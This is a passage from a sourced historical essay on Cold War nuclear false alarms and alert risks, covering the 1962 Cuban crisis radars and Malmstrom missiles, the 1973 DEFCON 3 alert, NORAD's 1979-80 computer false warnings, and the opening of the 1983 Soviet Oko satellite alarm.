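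What the captains had permission to do is unclear. According to the National Security Archive, they had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and pierced the hull. But when Captain Nikolai Shumkov of B-130 ordered his torpedoes prepared, the officer responsible for the nuclear one warned him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did". He had given the order to impress the political officer.

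Orlov thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch, because exhausted men were handling failing equipment. Burr and Blanton quote Joseph Bouchard, a historian of the naval operations, who agreed. They expected the United States to answer a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and American carriers in the area carried nuclear depth charges.

### Moorestown and Laredo, 28 October

The big American warning radars faced north, so they could not detect a missile from Cuba. The Air Force quickly put together an emergency network, code-named Falling Leaves, from three existing radars in New Jersey, Texas and Alabama. It expected five minutes of warning or less. Sagan pieced together what happened from log books, unit histories and interviews, and *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes his findings at length.

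Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at the radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD by telephone that a missile would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. According to Phillips, NORAD alerted its whole system. 9:02 passed without an explosion, and staff at Moorestown explained the mistake.

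The false alarm lasted only minutes, but the first evidence against it was that no explosion occurred. A commander can wait for that evidence only if he is willing to let the first missile hit before he responds. Kennedy had publicly promised full retaliation for a missile launched from Cuba, but he had not committed to ordering it within minutes.

The planners had intended the radars to check one another, but they wanted some warning of an attack as soon as possible, so they started using each radar when it was ready instead of waiting for all three. Moorestown began watching Cuba on 24 October. At 9 a.m. on 28 October, there was still no second radar to check its readings. The Texas radar, at Laredo, joined it later that day. Engineers had begun converting the Alabama radar, at Thomasville, only on 27 October, and it started watching Cuba before dawn on 30 October, according to McMullen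 and colleagues.

Moorestown's operators were also no longer receiving notice of when satellites were due to pass, because the facility that normally supplied it had been busy with other work since the crisis began. The Air Force had also switched the Laredo radar from tracking objects in space to watching for missiles.

A second radar would have helped most with the test tape, because a simulation running in New Jersey would not have appeared on a screen in Texas. It would have helped less with the satellite, which any radar pointing the right way could detect. To distinguish it from a missile, the operators needed a timetable of satellite passes or an infrared warning satellite, which the United States did not yet have.

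Operators at Laredo, which had only just begun operating, also made a false report at 5:26 p.m. the same day, when they mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. According to the passages from Sagan in Kelly, the control center's contractor crews had too little training, and the Air Force had not sent the maintenance instructions for the display equipment.

NORAD then made the error worse by mistaking the call from Laredo for one from Moorestown, the better radar. Suppose a report from Moorestown multiplied the odds of an attack by 100 and one from Laredo by only 5. Confusing the two would then make the evidence look 20 times stronger than it was. The mix-up also gave NORAD less reason to check with Moorestown, since its staff thought they already had Moorestown's report. Moorestown did not contradict the warning.

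By the time the news reached NORAD's commander, nothing had hit Georgia, and NORAD gave the warning "low credence". Khrushchev had agreed that morning to withdraw the missiles, which probably also helped, because it made an attack from Cuba much less likely than it had seemed the day before.

The official after-action reports on Falling Leaves recorded no serious false warnings and recommended using the network again in any future crisis. Sagan found at least three false warnings in the log books and other records, including an earlier scare at Moorestown over an American test missile. There may have been more. In a comment under Kelly's post, a man who identified himself as a radar operator at Thomasville recalled another "false launch" there, which the crew quickly recognized as false. NORAD's history of the second half of 1962 covered the crisis in six of its 88 pages.

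## How raising the alert level created new ways to fail, 1962 to 1976

The wiring mistake at Volk Field would have mattered much less in an ordinary week, when the airfield had no nuclear-armed interceptors. Scott Sagan found many such cases in the records of October 1962. In *The Limits of Safety*, he argued that commanders' preparations for war created new ways for accidents to happen.

Sagan was testing two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that an organization can run a hazardous system almost without accidents if it puts safety first, trains constantly, builds in backups and learns from its mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the rival theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are normal, or to be expected, in systems that are both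 complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that interact in such complicated ways that small failures can combine into something nobody planned for and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Backups may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Sagan's conclusions about nuclear forces were closer to Perrow's theory than to high reliability theory, even though few organizations had stronger reasons to avoid accidents. An alert worsens both of Perrow's conditions for accidents, complex interactions and tight coupling. It puts weapons and crews into rarely practiced arrangements and leaves less time to notice that something is wrong.

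### Bypassed safeguards at Malmstrom

The Air Force was still preparing its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when SAC went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October 1962. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so a crew could fire it much faster than the older liquid-fueled missiles. Accidental launch was already a concern, and papers in the *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) list an August 1961 study of "Possible Increased Protection Against Inadvertent Launch" for this missile.

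According to Phillips's list for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, staff at Malmstrom sped up work on the Minuteman missiles by skipping the normal handover procedures and safety checks. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *The ICBM turns 60* dates the first missile's readiness to 26 October, at a site near Monarch. The launch equipment and codes were supposed to stay in separate storage until armed guards could escort them, but no guards were available, so staff put everything in the silo. (Phillips may mean the control center, since Minuteman crews worked some distance from the silo.) A single operator could then have launched an armed missile at a target in the Soviet Union, although the design normally required crews in two control centers to agree.

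Sagan presented this finding at a conference shortly before the book came out. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reported him as saying that officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch immediately, and that someone altered the evidence during a later investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out. If so, the Air Force could not learn from the episode, which is a problem for high reliability theory in particular.

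Nobody is known to have tried to launch a Malmstrom missile without orders. The crews took the missiles on and off alert for the rest of the crisis as they found and corrected faults. But a few more missiles added very little, because the United States already had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, by Katzenstein's figure.

### Unfamiliar configurations

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally used its intercontinental missiles for tests. After the move to DEFCON 3, crews there put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten missiles. They left the tenth alone because it was due for a test flight, and launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further orders from Washington.

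Sources differ on whether the missile was a Titan or an Atlas. Phillips calls it a Titan but relies on Sagan, whose book, as excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), identifies it as an Atlas. It cannot have been a Titan II, because the first Titan II test from Vandenberg was in February 1963, according to Wetmore's *Titan II blasts its way into history*. It was almost certainly an Atlas. Phillips may have confused it with a Titan II that the Air Force launched from Florida the same afternoon, which briefly worried the radar operators at Moorestown. The order to give warning radars advance notice of American tests came only after that scare.

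Sagan worried that Soviet intelligence might learn about the nine warheads and then mistake the tenth missile for the start of an attack. The Soviets would have had to find out about both the warheads and the launch within a few days, and Michael Krepon points out in his Arms Control Wonk article that Moscow had no early warning satellites in 1962. The danger was therefore probably modest, but it existed only because the test crew kept to a peacetime schedule while the crews next to them prepared for war.

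SAC's bombers had a similar problem. SAC kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them. One route ran from the northern tip of Canada across the Arctic Ocean to Alaska. On 23 August 1962, a crew on this route made a 20-degree navigational error and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. American planners believed that the interceptors there could fly 400 miles. The planners decided to move the route, but the orders had not gone out by October, and B-52s flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

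The clearest example of what Perrow meant came on 21 January 1968. No superpower crisis was under way, although North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* two days later. According to Phillips, NORAD had three ways of checking on the warning radar at Thule in Greenland: a direct radio link, a bomb alarm, and a radio relay through a B-52 flying nearby. The route map the President had approved did not show bombers near Thule. The B-52 caught fire, and the crew bailed out before they could contact SAC. The empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The high explosive in its nuclear weapons went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion, an outcome the weapons' designers could not then guarantee. A nuclear explosion would have turned the bomb alarm red and might have silenced both radio links, just as a Soviet attack on Thule would have done. The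 plane meant to help NORAD tell an accident from an attack could therefore have caused an accident that looked like an attack.

### Delegated authority

On 22 October 1962 the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, and NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking Moscow. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered DEFCON 3 but let Norstad decide whether to follow the order, and he held back. Several commanders below him nevertheless raised their bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain to DEFCON 3 or a similar level. Phillips attributes this largely to General Truman Landon, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe and had begun alert procedures on 17 October, five days before Kennedy's speech.

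Air Marshal Cross, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, also acted on his own, without authorization from Macmillan or the Minister of Defence. He extended a readiness exercise on 26 October because of the crisis, and later readied the British nuclear force so that it could launch within 15 minutes. A Soviet analyst who saw American, NATO and British forces preparing in the same week could reasonably have taken this for a coordinated plan.

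McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the risk of nuclear war had been small because the two leaders had "unchallenged final control". They did control the decision to attack, but they had much less control over what their forces appeared to be doing, which was all the other side could see. Delegation sometimes reduced the danger as well as adding to it. Katzenstein credits base commanders and submarine captains with stopping several escalations in 1962, which they could do because they did not have to wait for orders.

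### Less time to check, October 1973

After the Cuban crisis, the United States next raised its DEFCON level worldwide during the Yom Kippur War. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and by 24 October Israeli troops were surrounding an Egyptian army despite a United Nations ceasefire. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon, proposing that the two countries enforce the ceasefire together and warning that Moscow might otherwise act alone. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, called a meeting of senior officials, who ordered DEFCON 3 without Nixon's direct participation.

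Quandt, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, calls Kissinger's moves a "highly risky series of steps" in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2023). Burr and Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, consider Brezhnev's warning a bluff and the alert an overreaction. The alert was meant as a message. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) records that the American reply to Brezhnev was "not yet firm" but included a "signal of elevation in force readiness". Washington had therefore sent the signal before settling the wording of its reply. By the National Security Archive's count, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert.

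About 16 hours into the alert, the klaxon sounded in the bomber crews' quarters at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan. The crews ran to their B-52s and started the engines before the command post recalled them. Workmen repairing another klaxon at the base softball field had accidentally set off the one in the quarters. Phillips says the whole base's alarm system went off, but SAC's chronology mentions only that building.

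Workmen could have made this mistake in any month, but the alert changed how other people might interpret it. Crews already at DEFCON 3 had good reason to think the alarm was real, and Soviet observers might have taken a sudden take-off for the next American step. No bomber left the ground, and there is no sign that Moscow noticed. SAC made a much more visible move that same day, when it began flying 71 B-52s home from Guam to rebuild its nuclear force in the United States.

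The White House also had a scare that morning, when an intercepted Soviet message seemed to suggest that Soviet troops were on their way to Cairo. Kissinger made the simplest check available by asking the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and in this case it worked. Dobrynin explained that they were a small group of observers sent to monitor the ceasefire.

### The radiation reading

A doubtful sensor reading may have contributed to the decision to go on alert. According to Acton and Blanchette's *The United States' Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Dangerously Entangled* (Foreign Policy, 2019), American equipment picked up apparent radiation from a Soviet freighter bound for Egypt, and officials concluded that Moscow was sending nuclear warheads to Cairo. Acton and Blanchette think this conclusion was "almost certainly" wrong and that the detector was unreliable.

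The fear had some basis, since Egypt had Soviet Scud missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Quandt recalls reports that ships passing through the Dardanelles had triggered a monitoring system, and that at least one later docked in Alexandria.

It is less clear how much the reading mattered. A report by the news agency JTA on declassified CIA briefings presents it as the reason for the alert. Acton and Blanchette write only that the alert was "partly" a response to it, and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, later said that he had been concerned but had thought warheads unlikely. Brezhnev's letter probably mattered more, because officials ordered the alert at a meeting called to answer it. The reading is better evidence that a weak signal can add to an existing fear than it is for the suggestion, in the opening of the Foreign Policy article, that a faulty detector nearly caused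 a war.

### How two alerts can drive each other upward

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that American and Soviet forces had in effect become a single system. Each side's sensors watched the other side's forces and were closely tied to its own. Bracken compared this with the mobilizations of 1914, in which each army's preparations gave its neighbors a reason to start theirs. The process would go roughly like this:

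1. One side raises its readiness, perhaps because of a false alarm, and regards this as a precaution.
2. The other side's sensors detect the change but cannot show the reason for it.
3. Its commanders cannot safely assume that the move is harmless, so they disperse bombers or send submarines to sea.
4. The first side detects these moves, which seem to confirm its original fear.
5. It takes a further precaution, and the process repeats.

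This sequence can happen without anyone wanting a war or making an obvious mistake, because the same move can have several purposes. Perkovich (2026) lists three: preparing to launch, showing an adversary how serious the situation is, and making forces harder to destroy.

Bayes' rule shows the error in step 4. Suppose Soviet bombers would certainly disperse before a planned attack, and would disperse for innocent reasons on 5 percent of ordinary days. A dispersal is then 20 times as likely if an attack is planned as if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. After an American alert, however, a Soviet government with no plan to attack might disperse its bombers 80 percent of the time to protect them. The ratio falls to 1.25, so the dispersal is almost no evidence of an attack. An American officer who still uses 20 overstates the odds of an attack by a factor of 16.

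Whether the process dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side raises its readiness by half as much as the other just did, an American increase of 1 unit leads Moscow to add 0.5, then Washington to add 0.25, and so on. The American total levels off at about 1.3 units. If each responds with an increase 90 percent as large, the American total levels off at about 5.3 units. If each matches the other in full, readiness keeps rising until one side reaches its highest alert level or decides to stop.

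The historical record supports the first few steps of Bracken's argument. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, concludes that Moscow probably answered the American nuclear alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 with alerts of its own, or at least prepared to. The evidence for 1973 is a report that Moscow issued a preliminary order to begin an alert. Burr and Kimball, however, write that the Soviets were disconcerted but "did not react". Both accounts could be true if the order went no further. In 1962 the Soviets raised their alert level, but not as far as the Americans did. All of these spirals stopped early, so the later steps remain a theory.

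An adversary can also completely misunderstand the purpose of an alert. In October 1969 Nixon secretly ordered an alert to frighten Moscow into helping end the Vietnam War, and SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska on 18-hour flights (see Sagan and Suri, *The Madman Nuclear Alert*). Nixon gave no explanation, and Acton thinks the Soviets, who were in a border dispute with China, may have taken the alert as a warning not to attack the Chinese.

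### The case for alerts

A government that leaves its bombers parked together and its submarines in port during a crisis gives an enemy a reason to strike first and itself a reason to fire early, before it loses them. Dispersing the bombers and sending the submarines to sea reduces both pressures. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), which wants to take land-based missiles off high alert, accepts this reasoning for submarines because an enemy cannot easily destroy them at sea, so there is little pressure to launch their missiles on warning. Hermann, writing about crisis stability in the 1980s, extends the point to command systems, arguing that a leader can wait if he expects to be able to give orders after an attack.

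This argument supports alert measures such as sending submarines out of port, which makes the force harder to destroy without making it easier to fire by mistake. But it doesn't justify the way the Malmstrom missiles were readied, because their crews gained speed by giving up a safeguard.

Kennedy and Khrushchev became more cautious in October 1962, but they could not fix a klaxon or a bomber route that they did not know about. Their caution fits the view of Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to shape American thinking about deterrence, that leaders become more careful as they get closer to nuclear war. Schelling also held that decisions cause nuclear wars, not accidents. As Katzenstein tells it, he could think of no plausible path to nuclear war when the film director Stanley Kubrick asked for one.

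No alert ever led to a launch, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes in a paper on past mishaps that several things have to go wrong before a weapon launches or explodes by accident, and that in most incidents only one or two did. Such a record could show either that the safeguards work or that they keep failing, a problem Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute also uses in its discussion of false alarms. Worldwide increases in the DEFCON level were also rare, and Smithsonian Magazine counts only three during the Cold War. Even if each had carried a one in five chance of a launch, which is surely too high, the chance of no launch across all three would have been about half.

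### The hotline and the agreements of the 1970s

During the Cuban crisis, important messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link, and it was working by the end of August. The hotline was a teletype, not a telephone, so each side received a written text that it could translate carefully.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 specified what the two sides had to tell each other. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. Each side also had to notify the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, which would have covered events like the solar storm of 1967. Planned missile launches had to be announced in advance if they would go beyond the launching country's territory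 in the direction of the other country. A test from California into the Pacific did not clearly fall under that rule, and the two countries did not agree to announce all long-range missile launches until 1988.

None of this obliged either government to explain a change in its alert level. A further agreement in June 1973 committed them to "urgent consultations" if a risk of nuclear war arose. Four months later, the United States went to DEFCON 3 before answering Brezhnev's letter.

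In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on the messages they would exchange in a nuclear emergency, which the Americans called NUCFLASH messages. It updated a 1971 revision of the hotline arrangements and took effect in March 1977. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol seems to have stayed entirely secret until the Carter Presidential Library released it in 2013.

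## False attacks on American screens, 1979 and 1980

The agreements of the 1970s covered things a warning system might detect, such as an unidentified object or signs of jamming. On four occasions between November 1979 and June 1980, screens at American command posts showed Soviet missiles that no sensor had detected. The false data came from NORAD's own computers.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

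NORAD processed its warning data on a computer system called 427M. It was using a simulated Soviet attack to test software on that system when, on 9 November 1979, part of the simulation got into the live warning display. The system automatically sent the warning to the other American command posts and to centers in Canada and Britain. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

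Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was a simulation, and a duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which a President could direct a nuclear war, took off without the President or Brown.

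Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the officers also received some sensor data directly. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the missiles on the display. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. SAC had no direct lines for sensor data in 1961, when it could not tell a broken relay from an attack.

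Brown's six minutes may not include NORAD's formal verdict. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for that, although the test data ran for only three. (A headline on the National Security Archive's posting has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". It seems to have lost the word "no".)

Accounts also differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes both forces on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown was defending the system, but he wrote to the President within two weeks of the event, so his account is probably more reliable.

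The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was meant to be running and the mystery was how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure" could not be replicated. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

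### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 November, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a message from Brezhnev, according to Carter's secretary of state (Vance, 1979). Vance listed the message sixth in that evening's report to the President, below the American hostages in Iran and a possible nuclear test in the South Atlantic.

Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wanted such errors ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown at the time, because it meant the world could come to the edge of war without American leaders knowing. When Senator Gary Hart asked about this on a visit to NORAD, the briefers answered that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false. On that view, the procedure worked properly when nobody woke or interrupted the President,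 but from Moscow it could look as though the military had launched aircraft on its own.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. NATO ministers were due to decide in December on new American missiles in Western Europe, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the protest the start of a propaganda campaign. His evidence was that the Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same position. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the American account of the incident in advance, partly for this reason.

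Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether Washington would not also worry if the Soviet Union had a similar false alert. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he objected to the "gratuitously snotty" draft reply and to official complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare. Odom reported that Shulman saw no reason to burden relations with another protest, and Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote "he is right!!" in the margin.

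Vance had approved the harsh version by accident, so it went out anyway. On 4 December, three weeks after the protest, a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied that their concern had been natural and that they had not wanted a polemic. Odom may have been right that Brezhnev was using the incident for propaganda, but Brezhnev could also have been worried about it.

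### The failing chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the equipment that assembled these messages, a failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Because this equipment came after the computers that analyzed the sensor data, NORAD's own displays stayed correct, and its staff could not see what they were sending out.

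The error first appeared on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June it lasted much longer. The times below are approximate Washington times, and the surviving accounts do not fully agree on them.

| Time | What the displays showed | What people did |
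|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC saw 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no launches |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:29 | SAC's display had cleared | SAC had the crews shut down engines and stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC saw 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon saw 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon soon saw 220 intercontinental missiles that had "already impacted" | The duty officer convened a missile display conference |
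| 2:49 | | The duty officer convened a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had stopped believing the data within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers, although all were supposed to be receiving the same report.

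In November, little besides the missing sensor data had helped to expose the false alarm, because a simulated attack is meant to look real. The false attack produced by the chip in June looked very little like a real one. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, the officers might have taken their matching screens as confirmation, even though all the screens depended on one machine.

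The decision to call a threat assessment conference is harder to understand. Hart and Goldwater say it was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But NORAD had already reported that its sensors were clear, and the conference caused the Pacific Command's aircraft to take off and stay up for several hours. The President's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off outside Washington and held there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

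NORAD then put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error, and it recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's displays showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate post's showed 2,020. NORAD had installed software to recognize a repeat, but the error was not identified immediately, and SAC again ordered crews to start their engines. The conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

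Hart and Goldwater's argument for starting engines early is a reasonable defense of SAC's first order on 3 June. It is less convincing for 6 June, when SAC knew that this display had shown false missiles three days earlier.

Even the explanation for June is not quite complete, though the chip was still the most likely cause. Engineers found tarnish on its pins, but several laboratories ruled out the tarnish as the problem, and in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. A chip that writes 2s also doesn't obviously explain why a 6 or a 9,000 appeared.

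### Brzezinski's call at three in the morning

The best-known story about these alarms comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls again to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. He is a minute away from calling the President when Odom rings a third time to say that other warning systems show nothing.

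The night-time call to Brzezinski fits the false alarm of 3 June 1980 better than that of 9 November 1979. The June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, while the November alarm came in mid-morning. The figure of 2,200 missiles also fits June better, since the faulty chip's errors consisted mostly of 2s and 0s. Kimball gives 3 June as the date, and a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom on that night's conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The Archive's 2012 collection dated the call to 9 November because Gates blamed exercise tapes for the alarm. The call of October 1979, when Odom heard about a single missile off Oregon, does not fit, because Odom told Brzezinski about it afterwards as something he did not already know.

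So the call probably took place on 3 June 1980, and Gates or Brzezinski attached the wrong cause to it. The claim that the President was nearly called is more doubtful. Odom had joined the October call when it became a threat assessment conference, and by the time the June alarm reached that stage, the command posts already thought the data were false. Odom may have heard earlier by another route, but otherwise it is hard to see how he could have spent several minutes passing on reports of an all-out attack. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and Brzezinski's fact sheet from that week does not mention a call.

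### How often alarms went up the ladder

Hart and Goldwater also published the first figures on how often the command posts met to discuss possible missiles.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980. This seems to be a mistake, because the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

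Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about 12 a day in early 1980. Officers therefore had a lot of practice at dismissing harmless detections, but much less at dealing with false data from the computers. NORAD estimated that the computers produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

There were roughly 3,850 missile display conferences in those 18 months, and nearly all of them began with something a sensor had picked up or with a change to the sensors. Two led to a threat assessment over a real object: the falling rocket body in October and the Soviet training launches in March. Only four computer errors are known from the same period, but two of them also led to threat assessments. A sensor usually reports one or two objects that an officer can compare with known launches and satellites, while a computer error can fill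 the screen with a mass attack.

### The repairs

After November, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. The Air Force then set up a separate test center for $16 million. Officials approved it in under two months, although such approvals normally took 12 to 18 months.

The June failures led to more changes:

- The filler message got a new format with no space for numbers of missiles.
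- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts.
- As an interim measure, a secure telephone link between the command posts stayed open at all times, so that officers could override a false display by voice.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

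NORAD also added a standard error check to its messages about nuclear attack, which had previously gone out without adequate checks of this kind. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of each message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a faulty part has changed a digit in between, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

GAO thought the computers themselves were inadequate. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD had to postpone 49 warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity, and it spent nearly $3 million a year getting their software to work in real time. Eight contractors reported to four offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The system was $80 million to $100 million over budget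 and years late, and the computers still had no uninterruptible power supply.

Hart and Goldwater blamed much of the delay on purchasing rules that treated warning computers like payroll computers. GAO found no evidence for this. It blamed the delay on divided management and the unsuitable computers, and the false alarms on bad procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. If GAO was right, buying newer computers faster would not have prevented either alarm.

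### Could it have gone worse?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting a nuclear war on 3 and 6 June. The equipment had produced false information, but people had recognized it as false and nobody had taken an irreversible step. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, similarly told the secretary of state that the computer was like a burglar alarm and had no direct part in decisions to retaliate. GAO was more worried and thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

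Brown had told Carter in November that the episode was reassuring overall. By 7 June he considered the situation "very serious", and his confidence in the computers had fallen further. He still insisted that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action.

Scott Sagan and Bruce Blair did not dispute that officers had caught these errors. Sagan objected that conditions had been favorable, with no confrontation or Soviet missile test at the time. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip let officials avoid asking why one chip could have such an effect. Blair argued that safeguards had weakened once the war plan included an option to launch under attack, because the older practice had been to wait for firmer confirmation.

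A crisis alone might not have been enough. Suppose an officer in a crisis put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10, and thought a display like the one on the screens was 100 times more likely if an attack was under way. The display would raise the odds to 10 to 1 in favor. But if working sensors would miss a mass attack only once in 10,000 times, seeing no attack on them would lower the odds to 1,000 to 1 against.

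That reassurance depends on trusting the sensors. If the officer thought there was a one in ten chance that an attacker had secretly blinded them, the final odds would be about even. Officers had reason to consider such tricks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data in the system. A fault like the one in June would therefore have been most dangerous during a crisis when the sensors were also down, distrusted or tracking real missiles.

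The June alarms offer a weak test of Sagan's argument. Relations were much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, yet officers still rejected the data quickly, and NORAD launched no fighters this time. The test is weak because few people expected war that week and the numbers on the screens made little sense.

It was also unclear how Soviet officers would interpret an American alert. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether an alert could start a chain reaction between the two countries' warning systems. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

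In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom called for an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review themselves. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted a command system that could survive a large attack, so that a President could respond at a time of his choosing rather than "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

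## The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The alarm came about six weeks before NATO's Able Archer exercise.

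### Watching from the side

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". A satellite that looks straight down has to pick out the heat of a missile's exhaust against the Earth, which also gives off heat and reflects sunlight. Oko's designers avoided this problem, and could use simpler sensors, by watching the American missile fields from such a low angle that a rising missile would appear against the darkness of space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) adds that Moscow mainly wanted to detect missiles launched from American soil, and that a satellite parked above the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations in the Soviet Union.

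Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on a long ellipse, at altitudes from about 600 km to 39,700 km. It had the right view of the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four satellites for continuous coverage. The Soviets planned for nine, and seven were working in September 1983.

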